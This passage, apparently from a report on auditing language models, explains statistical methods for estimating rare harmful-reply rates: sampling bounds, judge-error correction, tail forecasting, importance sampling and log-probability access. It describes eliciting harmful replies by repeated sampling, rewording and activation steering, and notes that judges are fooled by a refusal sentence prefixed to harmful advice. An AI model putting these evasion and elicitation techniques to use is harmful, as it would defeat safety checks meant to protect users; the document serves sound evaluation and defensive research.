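The previous section showed that asking 200 questions 100 times each estimates a failure rate less precisely than asking 20,000 questions once each. If no reply fails, asking the 200 questions repeatedly also gives a much weaker upper bound on the failure rate, because replies to the same question are not independent trials.

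The group has sampled only 200 questions independently. If none of them fails, the rule of three bounds the share of failing questions at 3/200, or 1.5 percent. This bound covers only questions that fail often enough to be noticed. A question that fails 3 percent of the time, for example, has a 95 percent chance of failing at least once in 100 replies. In the worst case, 1.5 percent of all questions fail every time, which would mean 15,000 failures in a million uses. The bound is 100 times weaker than it would be if the group had collected the same number of replies by sampling a new question for each one.

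The truth usually lies somewhere between 200 trials and 20,000. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a sliding scale, from groups of questions whose scores always match, where each group counts as one observation, to groups whose scores are unrelated. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of replies per prompt and ρ is the correlation between replies to the same prompt. ρ is 0 if all prompts have the same failure rate and 1 if every prompt either always fails or always passes. With 100 replies per prompt and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so the 20,000 replies give about as much information as 1,800 independent ones. Kaur treats that figure as a rough guide and recommends calculating the final interval with a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between prompts.

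If every reply passes, the data can't show whether failures would have been spread evenly or concentrated in a few prompts, so they can't be used to estimate ρ. Standard corrections are also too optimistic when there are only a few clusters, according to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), which takes the missing variance from earlier evaluations instead. The health group could roughly estimate ρ from an open model that fails on missed-dose questions, though the real assistant may behave differently. Otherwise, the cautious choice is to count prompts and accept the 1.5 percent.

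Published results don't always make clear which unit the tester counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model. The company sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported four cases in which a reply was more harmful than a standard refusal. Counted by prompt, the failure rate is between 0.33 and 3.09 percent. But users receive replies, and readers can't calculate the rate per reply because the card doesn't give the number of harmful replies among the 1,640.

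Prompts that all look different can also be clustered. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found signs of clustering in every benchmark it examined, and notes that people often build adversarial prompts by repeatedly reworking one weakness. The health group's 5,000 template questions cover only 20 medicines, which doesn't matter for a claim about the list itself. For a claim about medicines that aren't on the list, however, the group would have a sample of only 20, and finding no failures would put an upper bound of about 14 percent on the share of medicines with a problem. Even that bound assumes the group picked the 20 at random, whereas a pharmacist would have good reason to pick the common ones.

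### Stopping early and choosing prompts along the way

Auditors rarely follow a fixed plan to the end. They stop when they run out of money or find something interesting, and they use early results to decide what to ask next. Only some of these habits make the statistics invalid.

A group that stops a clean run early can still report a valid bound. If it stops after 8,000 replies without a failure, the bound is 3/8,000, or about 0.04 percent, even if it had planned to collect more. The bound would fall below the true failure rate p only if the first 3/p replies contained no failures, and the chance of that is 5 percent regardless of when the group planned to stop.

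Starting again after each failure gives auditors more chances to get a clean batch by luck. If an assistant fails once in 1,000 replies, a batch of 3,000 replies has a 5 percent chance of being clean. If the auditors discard each batch that contains a failure, perhaps because they have since improved the wording of their questions, they have a 40 percent chance of getting at least one clean batch in ten attempts. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) describes a safer rule, in which the tester chooses a tolerable failure rate beforehand and calculates how many clean trials it requires. A tolerance of 0.5 percent requires 598 clean trials, and a system that fails 1 percent of the time would have only a 0.25 percent chance of passing.

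Stopping at the first failure causes the opposite error. If the group then reports one failure divided by the number of replies so far, it will overstate the rate on average, because a failure that happens to come early produces a very high figure. For a true rate of one in 1,000, the reported rate would be about seven times too high on average. Retesting on a fixed number of fresh replies avoids this error too.

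Choosing prompts according to earlier results makes the failure rate harder to estimate. Suppose weekly medicines make up 10 percent of the question pool, but early failures lead the group to devote half its replies to them. If 10,000 replies about weekly medicines include 20 failures and 10,000 about other medicines include none, the raw failure rate is 0.1 percent. Weighting the two sets of replies by their share of the pool gives the correct estimate of 0.02 percent. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) covers more elaborate corrections, which require the probability that the tester would pick each prompt. When a language model invents the next prompt after reading the last reply, nobody knows that probability, so the results can't be weighted to estimate an average failure rate.

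An adaptive audit can still reject a claim that failures are rare. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, treat the audit as a series of bets against a claim such as "the model fails on no more than 1 percent of any group of questions that makes up at least 5 percent of use". The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money. In each round it picks any group that large, draws one question from it at random, and bets that the model fails on, say, 5 percent of the group. A failing reply multiplies the money by 0.05/0.01, or 5, and a passing reply multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the claim is true, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5 percent. The auditor can therefore choose each group based on earlier replies, check the total after every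 reply, and reject the claim as soon as the total reaches 20. Three failures would be enough if there were no more than 44 passes.

Zhou and colleagues tried their betting method on a system that extracts social information from clinical notes, where accuracy ranged from 58 to 100 percent across 28 categories. They report that audits of this type can reach a firm conclusion after as few as 20 observations. But those weaknesses were large, measured against an accuracy threshold of 83 percent, and betting doesn't make a failure of one in 10,000 easier to detect.

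When an adaptive search finds nothing, the result is hard to quantify. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 prompts, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial. Five separate searches that all find nothing would then show only that such a search succeeds at most 45 percent of the time. A single search can still provide strong evidence if it distinguishes well between safe and unsafe systems. In Kaur's illustration, a search succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is unsafe drop ninefold. With fixed prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean replies to shift the odds as much between failure rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000. To learn those percentages, the auditor needs to test its search on systems it already knows to be unsafe or acceptable. The health group could train an open model to give double-dose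 advice in certain situations and see how often its search finds the fault.

### When the judge makes mistakes

When failures are rare, even a good judge's flags can be mostly false alarms. Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is 0.1 percent, so 20 of the 20,000 replies are bad. A judge that catches 90 percent of failures will find 18 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the 19,980 good replies, it will add about 100 false alarms. The group would then see about 118 flags and might report a failure rate of 0.59 percent, nearly six times the real one.

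If the group knows how often the judge errs, it can work backwards. Let f be the share of replies that the judge flags, TPR the share of real failures it catches (the true positive rate) and FPR the share of good replies it wrongly flags (the false positive rate). Then f = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), and solving for p gives

p = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for failure rates. In the example, (0.0059 − 0.005)/(0.9 − 0.005) returns the true rate of 0.1 percent.

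The group doesn't know the error rates exactly, of course. It has to estimate them by having people label a calibration set of replies and comparing their labels with the judge's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how that uncertainty carries over into the final answer. If people have labelled m₀ good replies and m₁ failures, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

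[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

When failures are rare, p² is tiny, so the third term hardly matters, but the second can be far larger. With 1,000 labelled good replies, the health group's estimate would be 0.1 percent, plus or minus 0.5 percentage points. Even if the group knew both error rates exactly, the margin would still be 0.12 points, so the result would be consistent with no failures at all. The formula also becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, because it then divides by a number near zero.

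For rare failures, having people read every reply the judge flags works better. At half a minute each, 118 replies take about an hour, and this removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failures the judge missed. Reading a random sample of unflagged replies won't help much, because only two of the 19,882 are bad. The group can estimate how many the judge misses by giving it a set of known failures, some written by a pharmacist and some from the earlier search, and counting how many it catches. If it catches 90 percent, 18 confirmed failures suggest about 20 in total. The estimate will be too low if real failures are subtler than the known ones.

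If the judge flags nothing, its possible misses also raise the upper bound on the failure rate, from 3/n to 3/(TPR × n). For 20,000 replies, a judge that catches 90 percent of failures raises the bound only slightly, from 0.015 to 0.017 percent, but a poor judge can raise it much more.

Recent tests suggest that poor judges are common. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several judges with the majority vote of human labellers on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the task caught 97 percent of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. Three general chat models used as judges wrongly flagged few replies but caught only 6 to 65 percent of the harmful ones. With the worst of them, 20,000 replies without a flag would rule out only failure rates above 0.25 percent. Surrounding the unchanged harmful text with harmless framing reversed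 the chat models' verdicts 57 to 100 percent of the time, and in many cases a single sentence of refusal at the start was enough. This is worrying for a health audit because a reply could easily open with "I can't give medical advice" and then tell the user to take two tablets.

Using several judges together helps somewhat. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) used three automated evaluators on replies from commercial models, including Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The evaluators agreed with human labels on 89 percent of 600 examples, wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the harmless replies and missed 23.6 percent of the real failures. That false positive rate is low for a benchmark on which attacks often succeed, but it would produce about 460 false alarms among 20,000 mostly harmless replies.

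The worst results for automated judges come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which collected human labels for 6,642 replies that four open models gave under five kinds of attack. An automated judge had already flagged all of these replies as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed in 1,437 cases, or about 22 percent. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of the same replies, and even when the judges agreed almost unanimously, they could still be wrong. The test was hard because it included only replies that one judge had already flagged, and left out the obvious refusals that make up most of an ordinary audit. But an adversarial search collects the same kind of replies. If it keeps the highest-scoring ones, it also collects the judge's mistakes, and it finds more of them as it tries more replies.

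A high agreement rate alone doesn't show that a judge is good enough. If 0.1 percent of replies fail, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 99.9 percent of the time. *AdversaBench* (2026) reports a similar problem in a collection made up mostly of failures, where judges agreed often but barely more than they would by chance. The health group's rule is narrower than "harmful", so its judge may well do better than these. The group should still publish the judge's TPR and FPR, measured on replies from the assistant it is testing.

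### Failures that appear after thousands of replies

Most safety tests collect one reply per prompt, or a handful. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of sampling many replies to the same prompt. They sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark, to five small open models without any jailbreak (a trick to get around a model's refusals). They first collected one reply per request, always taking the most likely token, and then sampled 10,000 replies per request at a temperature of 1. A judge model scored every reply.

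| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful reply, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B looks very safe in the first column and rather unsafe in the second. The order of the models can change too. With few replies per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 replies per request it had given harmful answers to more. A ranking based on one reply per prompt may therefore not hold for an attacker who can try thousands of times.

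The second column is very sensitive to judge error. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, 63 percent of requests that never draw a harmful reply would still get at least one flag. Angell and colleagues used the same judge as *A Coin Flip for Safety*, though with a stricter cutoff. The judge can't have made that many mistakes on Olmo-3-7B, because more than 80 percent of requests to that model got no flags. But judges are more accurate on some models than on others, and some of Llama's 74 percent may be false alarms. The general pattern is hard to doubt because the increase appears in all five models, though the exact percentages are less certain.

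An outside auditor couldn't repeat this experiment on a commercial product at a reasonable price. It took more than three million replies per model, and the health group's entire budget would cover two requests. Angell and colleagues also developed a shortcut, importance sampling, which needs 10 to 20 times fewer replies but requires access to the model's weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that continues the most promising unfinished replies and drops the others, which requires control over each reply while the model is generating it.

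Even 10,000 harmless replies to one question would be weak evidence of how a model would answer the same question in other words. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewordings often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated failure rate went from one in 5,000 to 45 percent.

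Sampling more replies per prompt raises the number of prompts with at least one failure without changing the share of replies that fail. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) sent 5,694 prompts to the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B, first with 5 replies each and then, in a separate run, with 150. The share of unsafe replies was 7.50 percent in the first run and 7.54 percent in the second, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe reply rose from 771 to 1,554. The share of unsafe replies reflects the risk to someone who asks about a missed dose once or twice, and a modest number of replies can measure it. The number of prompts that can produce an unsafe reply matters more for an attacker who can keep retrying the same prompt.

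Broadwater and Broadwater also found two ways to choose which prompts to sample further when a first run finds no failures. Of the 4,923 prompts with no failures in the first run, 16 percent failed in the longer run. A program trained on the first run's results picked out the tenth of these prompts it rated most likely to fail, and 41 percent of them did. Choosing the prompts most similar in meaning to known failures worked nearly as well. Both methods need only text, so the health group could use them to pick questions for its search, though the judge in this study agreed with a human on only 80 percent of replies.

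### Forecasting failures from a small sample

A developer might want to know about failures too rare to appear in any test of practical size. Jones and colleagues propose forecasting them by extrapolating from each prompt's failure rate, which they call its elicitation probability. Most prompts have a rate near zero, but a few have higher ones, so the highest rate is likely to rise as people send more prompts. If the highest rates rise in a regular way, a tester can measure the trend on a small sample of prompts and extend it to a larger number.

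The regularity comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues convert each prompt's failure rate p into a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. If the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of the three standard shapes for extreme values, then the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is a straight line, aψ + b, once ψ is large enough. The tester fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample. To forecast the worst of n prompts, the tester sets the share equal to 1/n and solves for the score:

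ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The slope a is negative, so the forecast rises with n. The last step converts the score back into a failure rate, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

In practice, this means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the group tests 1,000 prompts, and the failure rate is 0.01 percent at the top 1 percent of prompts and 0.1 percent at the top 0.1 percent. The natural logarithms, with the sign reversed, are 9.2 and 6.9, a drop to three-quarters. Two more steps give 5.2 and 3.9, which correspond to failure rates of about 0.6 and 2 percent. The forecast is that the worst prompt among 100,000 will fail about 2 percent of the time, although no prompt at that level has appeared in the sample. (The real method fits a line to ten points instead of two.)

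Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure rate among 10,000 to 90,000, then checked the forecasts against the rest of the prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the Gumbel method. Forecasts of this quality are useful for deciding whether a risk is negligible or serious, but they are too rough to support a claim such as "fewer than one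 in 100,000".

In most of these tests, the researchers used log-probabilities to calculate the chance of one specific harmful sentence. This let them measure very small rates without waiting for a failure, but it did not count other wordings of the same advice. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 or 500 replies per prompt and checked each for a keyword, which requires only text. The highest rates often followed the expected line there too, and 75 percent of the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time. The experiment covered 10,000 prompts, so it needed at least a million replies.

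The health group could collect 100 replies to each of 200 prompts. A prompt that fails once in 10,000 replies would almost always show a failure rate of zero in 100 replies, and the score for a zero rate can't be used to fit the line. The group would need about ten prompts with visible failures before it could fit the line, and by then it would already know that the assistant fails. With text alone, the method can help predict how much worse a known problem will become at scale, but it can't warn early of a failure that nobody has seen.

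The forecasts also assume that the test prompts and the prompts people will later send come from the same distribution, which an outsider can't check. A provider can get close to this by sampling its own usage records or running a small public trial, although Jones and colleagues note that users' habits change and attackers adapt. The health group has no such records, so it doesn't know how many users write in Spanish, ask on behalf of a child or mention the missed dose halfway through a long conversation.

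The 3/n bound needs the same assumption when it is applied to real use. Kaur shows that without some link between the test prompts and real ones, a test that finds no failures places no limit on failures in deployment. Kaur also compared two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. This is partly by design, since such collections are meant to imitate attackers. No large public record of real attacks exists to compare them with.

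A small gap in the list can matter more than sampling error. Suppose 2 percent of real missed-dose questions come from parents asking about a child's medicine, the assistant gets 5 percent of those wrong, and the group's list contains only questions about adults. The group could collect 20,000 replies with no failures and correctly report an upper bound of 0.015 percent on the failure rate for its list, while the assistant gave dangerous advice in answer to 0.1 percent of real missed-dose questions.

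## What does an auditor lose when log-probabilities are withheld?

An auditor who can only count failing replies has to wait for a failure before measuring how often it happens. Log-probabilities remove that wait when the auditor wants to know how likely the model is to give a particular reply. The auditor writes the reply and reads off its probability, even if the model would produce it only once in a billion attempts.

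### Scoring a reply the auditor wrote

To score a chosen reply, the auditor gives the model the prompt with the reply already attached and looks up the probability of each token that actually comes next. Adding the logarithms gives the score of the whole reply:

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the reply. Because the text is already complete, the model can process all positions in one pass.

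Suppose the health group wants to know how likely the assistant is to begin a reply with "Take both tablets tonight". The model gives "Take" a probability of 0.2, then "both" 0.001, "tablets" 0.6 and "tonight" 0.3. The product is 0.000036, or about one in 28,000, and the natural log-probability is −10.2. From the individual probabilities, the group can also see that the main reason this reply is unlikely is the low probability of "both". If rewording the question raised that probability to 0.1 without changing the others, the bad advice would become 100 times as likely.

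The longer a specific reply is, the harder it is to find by sampling. A 20-token reply in which every token has a probability of 0.5 has a probability of 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. An auditor would need to sample about a million replies to see it once, which would cost about $42,000 at the prices and lengths assumed earlier. With log-probabilities, the auditor could calculate the reply's probability by having the model read the question and reply once, for about a quarter of a cent.

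An auditor who controls the opening words of the model's reply can get a similar result from text alone. The auditor supplies the first token and samples the second 100 times, then supplies the first two and samples the third 100 times, and so on. For the 20-token reply, this takes 2,000 short requests, and multiplying the 20 observed frequencies would usually give the reply's probability to within a factor of two. But many frontier models no longer let callers write the start of a reply, so auditors mostly can't use this method either.

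### Failures too rare to count

Counting outputs can't measure the probability of very rare events. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that if an event is much rarer than one in n, the average over n samples is almost always zero. An auditor would therefore usually get the same result for a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, which might matter for a service with billions of users, as for 10⁻²⁰, which would not.

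With log-probabilities, the health group could write 50 typical pieces of double-dose advice and score each one against all 5,000 questions on its list. That would take 250,000 scores and no sampling. Each score would be a lower bound on the question's failure rate, because the assistant could also word the same bad advice in other ways. The scores could therefore show that the assistant fails on some question at least once in 100,000 replies, a rate that a sample of 20,000 replies would probably miss. They couldn't set an upper bound on the failure rate, as the rule of three from the previous section does.

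### A search that can't see its progress

Rare failures also make it hard to search for prompts that cause them. Suppose the group rewords one question four times, and each version is more likely than the last to make the model advise a double dose.

| Version of the question | Failure rate | Natural logarithm | Chance of any failure in 100 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | −20.7 | 0.00001% |
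| First rewording | 1 in 10,000,000 | −16.1 | 0.001% |
| Second rewording | 1 in 100,000 | −11.5 | 0.1% |
| Third rewording | 1 in 10,000 | −9.2 | 1% |
| Fourth rewording | 1 in 100 | −4.6 | 63% |

With the third column, the group would see an improvement at every step and know to keep going in the same direction. With text alone, the first four versions would almost certainly each show zero failures in 100 replies. The group would have no reason to prefer the third rewording to the original, although it is 100,000 times more likely to produce a failure, and might drop it one step before finding one.

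Real models show jumps of this size. In the rewording test by Angell and colleagues, Phi-4's estimated failure rate on a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender rose from about one in 200 billion to about one in 670. The first figure is very uncertain, because nobody could check it by sampling. Even at the higher rate, an auditor who sampled 100 replies would see no failure 86 percent of the time. Other rewordings, such as the one about xenophobia in the previous section, had effects that a text-only auditor would notice at once.

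A text-only search can therefore find a weakness if a single rewording exposes it, but it works poorly when several small changes have to build on one another. The judge's graded scores partly compensate when replies get gradually worse before one breaks the rule, but sometimes the replies don't change until one breaks it. A model that has learned to refuse a request may refuse it in the same words whether the chance of compliance is one in a billion or one in 10,000. This may be why log-probabilities helped Li and colleagues' investigator far more with harmful requests than with false beliefs.

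### Noisier scores on ordinary tests

Log-probabilities also help with common failures. Suppose the group turns its questions into a multiple-choice test in which option B is always the double dose. If it samples one answer per question, it records only a 0 or a 1, but if it can read the probability of "B", it records 0.3 for a question that the model gets wrong 30 percent of the time. Charnock and colleagues, citing Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, note that evaluators with log-probabilities can estimate more accurately because they don't need to rely on sampling.

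Reading the probabilities directly removes the sampling noise from the variance formula given earlier, leaving only the term for differences between prompts. In the earlier example, where 1 percent of questions fail 30 percent of the time and the rest never fail, this cuts the variance by 70 percent, so about 6,000 questions with log-probabilities would give as precise an estimate as 20,000 sampled answers. The benefit depends on the kind of failure. If every question has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, all the noise comes from sampling, and a single reading gives the exact failure rate. If each question either always fails or always passes, there is no sampling noise to remove, so log-probabilities don't improve the estimate.

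This works well only when the answer is a single token. The group mainly wants to know what the assistant tells people in free text, and it can't list every sentence that would mean a double dose.

### Importance sampling

An auditor can avoid guessing the wording of a failure by having a badly behaved model write the replies, then correcting for how much more often that model misbehaves than the target. Angell and colleagues used this method, called importance sampling, to estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to a particular prompt.

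Let p(y) be the probability that the target model gives reply y, and let h(y) be 1 if the judge counts y as a failure and 0 if not. The failure rate is the total probability of all failing replies. Now take a second model, called the proposal, which gives reply y with probability q(y). Multiplying and dividing by q(y) leaves the total unchanged:

failure rate = Σ p(y) h(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × h(y)

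The expression on the right is an average over replies drawn from the proposal. The auditor can therefore sample k replies from the proposal and calculate

estimate = (1/k) × Σ [p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)] × h(yᵢ)

The auditor weights each failing reply by the target's probability of writing it divided by the proposal's. Suppose the target recommends a double dose once in 10,000 replies and the proposal does so half the time. If the proposal words its bad advice in the same ways, and in the same proportions, as the target, every failing reply gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About 250 of 500 replies fail, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500, which is the correct one in 10,000. The standard error is about 4.5 percent of the estimate. The auditor would need about five million replies from the target itself to match that precision.

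The auditor can compute q(yᵢ) because the proposal is the auditor's own model. The formula also needs p(yᵢ), the target's probability of writing the proposal's reply, which a text-only API doesn't return. Without it, the auditor has bad replies from the proposal but can't tell how often the target would write them.

In practice, the savings are much smaller than in the example, because no proposal matches the target's proportions so closely. If the proposal rarely produces a kind of bad advice that is common among the target's bad replies, a few replies get enormous weights and the estimate becomes unstable. If it never produces that kind of advice, the estimate leaves it out. The proposal therefore needs to resemble the target in everything except how often it misbehaves.

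Angell and colleagues achieved this by altering the target itself. They ran it on safe and unsafe examples, averaged its internal activations over each set, and took the difference between the two averages. Adding a multiple of that difference to the activations while the model is writing makes harmful replies more likely, a technique known as activation steering. They adjusted three settings:

- the strength of the steering
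- how far to blend the steered model's token probabilities with the original's
- how many tokens the steered model writes before the original takes over

Switching partway keeps the weights from becoming extreme. After the switch, both models give each token the same probability, so those tokens cancel out of p(y)/q(y) and only the opening affects the weight. To choose the settings, the researchers tried different combinations on a tenth of the prompts and kept the one closest to the ideal proposal.

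With the 10- to 20-fold saving from the previous section, 500 replies were enough to estimate failure rates of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary replies would have only a 5 percent chance of containing a failure. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts on ordinary questions, with the largest gains for the rarer behaviour. The researchers checked these estimates against counts from 10,000 replies, but such counts are rough for rare failures. Ten failures in 10,000 replies, for example, are consistent with any rate from about 0.05 to 0.18 percent. For the harmful requests, the comparison left out prompts with no failures in 10,000 replies, so the accuracy of the smallest estimates is unknown.

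Repeating this work would take more than log-probabilities, because steering requires access to the model's activations. Angell and colleagues suggest that future methods might need only the ability to set the start of a reply and see the target's token probabilities. An auditor might also use an open model as the proposal and ask the provider only to score its replies. But small differences between the models would add up, making long replies harder to handle than short ones. If the target gave each token a log-probability 0.1 lower than the open model did, the weight of a 300-token reply would shrink by a factor of e³⁰, or about ten trillion.

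Wu and Hilton had tried importance sampling on language models two years earlier, but with unusual prompts rather than the unusual replies that Angell and colleagues sampled. At the Alignment Research Center, they studied three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often a random input would make a given token the model's top choice. They found the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

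Wu and Hilton's importance-sampling methods used gradients to find inputs that favoured the token, then reweighted the results. Two other methods extrapolated from the model's internal numbers without needing to find a failure. One of them split each activation into two parts, treated the parts as independent and recombined them in every pairing, which produced billions of combinations from 65,000 samples. Importance sampling usually gave the best estimates, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. They were still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find examples of the failure, which may be as hard as the adversarial search itself.

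The simplest of Wu and Hilton's methods needs less access than the others. It records how far the target token's score falls below the top score on each input, fits a bell curve to those gaps, and calculates how often the gap should close. At a temperature of 1, the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their scores, so an auditor with log-probabilities for the target and top-scoring tokens could measure the same gaps. But Wu and Hilton meant the method only as a baseline, and they tuned it using known true token probabilities, which an outside auditor would not have.

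### What log-probabilities leave out

An API that offers log-probabilities may still not let auditors get the probability of a reply they choose. OpenAI's reference for its Chat Completions API describes log-probabilities for the tokens in the model's own reply, plus up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position. The API has no field for submitting a different reply and getting its probability.

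Even this limited information would help the health group. In the example from the first section, the assistant had written "If you missed a dose, take" and gave "two" a probability of 0.01 as the next word. A single safe reply would reveal that number, whereas an auditor with text alone would need about 100 replies to see "two" once. But the list wouldn't show what would have followed "two", which might have been "tablets" or "minutes to read the leaflet".

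Bad advice can also take many forms. If the assistant has 1,000 ways of recommending a double dose, each with a probability of one in a million, its failure rate is one in 1,000. Scoring any one of them would understate the problem a thousandfold. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues had this weakness, because most of them used the probability of one fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues' estimates count every wording that the judge recognises as harmful, and they used these estimates to make forecasts of their own. If F is the share of prompts whose failure rate is at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds the threshold is

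1 − Fⁿ

If 99.9 percent of prompts fail less than a tenth of the time, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts will fail a tenth of the time or more. The researchers estimated F from 30 percent of a set of 7,725 reworded requests and predicted the worst cases among the rest quite accurately. Because both groups came from the same set of rewordings, the test doesn't show how well such forecasts would work on real users' questions.

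Hidden reasoning, which the first section described, creates a harder problem. If r is the reasoning and a the answer, the answer's probability is

P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

The log-probability of a visible answer measures only P(a | x, r), the probability of that answer given the prompt and the reasoning sampled in that run. Suppose the assistant misstates the strength of a tablet in its reasoning in one run out of 100. After that mistake it gives the dangerous answer 90 percent of the time, and otherwise it gives it once in a million. The true failure rate is about 0.9 percent. But in 99 runs out of 100, the log-probabilities would give the dangerous answer a probability of one in a million. Auditors would have to sample many runs to find the bad reasoning, as they would if they were estimating the failure rate by counting dangerous answers.

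Importance sampling can in principle handle reasoning models. Angell and colleagues wrote out a version for them but did not test it. That version requires the target's probability for the reasoning and the answer together, and the large commercial providers don't even return the text of the reasoning.

Log-probabilities describe only the model, so they also don't account for safety filters. A reply that the model is likely to write may never reach a user if a filter blocks it.

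### What the providers return in late 2026

OpenAI does not return log-probabilities for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists this restriction in the entry for the model's release on September 3, along with a ban on custom temperature and top-p values. The entry for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, doesn't mention log-probabilities.

The restriction depends on whether the model is reasoning. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they have set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies they can return log-probabilities with reasoning switched off. But if a product normally uses reasoning, those log-probabilities would describe the model in a mode its users never encounter.

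On November 24, OpenAI released four model configurations for clinical questions, and two of them use GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. If a health assistant ran on either model, the group couldn't obtain log-probabilities even with an API key from the assistant's operator.

Documentation doesn't always match what an API does. Microsoft's guide to the OpenAI models it offers on its Azure cloud service covers releases up to GPT-5.5 and lists log-probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models. Yet developers who tested OpenAI's own API in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got log-probabilities for the chosen tokens from four models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. When they asked for two or more alternatives per position, three of the four returned a server error, though one developer later found that the request had started working on GPT-5.4. An auditor who plans to use log-probabilities should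 therefore test the exact model and settings first, and save the results early.

Anthropic's compatibility layer lets software written for OpenAI's API call Claude models. *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer's documentation page, marks both log-probability settings as "Ignored", so a request that includes them succeeds but returns no log-probabilities. The page does not cover Anthropic's main API.

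*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced in July 2025 that log-probabilities were available for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, covering the chosen token and its top alternatives. Developers later reported losing them on newer models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user quotes an error message indicating that previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro do not support the feature, which the user says had worked until that day. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reports getting none from either model, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. These reports are not official policy, and J_Kvt asks Google whether the change is a bug or deliberate.

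### Why providers withhold them, and what auditors could have instead

OpenAI's and Anthropic's pages don't give a reason for the restrictions, but researchers have identified two plausible ones. The first is that log-probabilities can reveal how a model is built. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Carlini and colleagues (2024) on inferring a model's size and architecture from them, and Finlayson and colleagues published a related method the same year.

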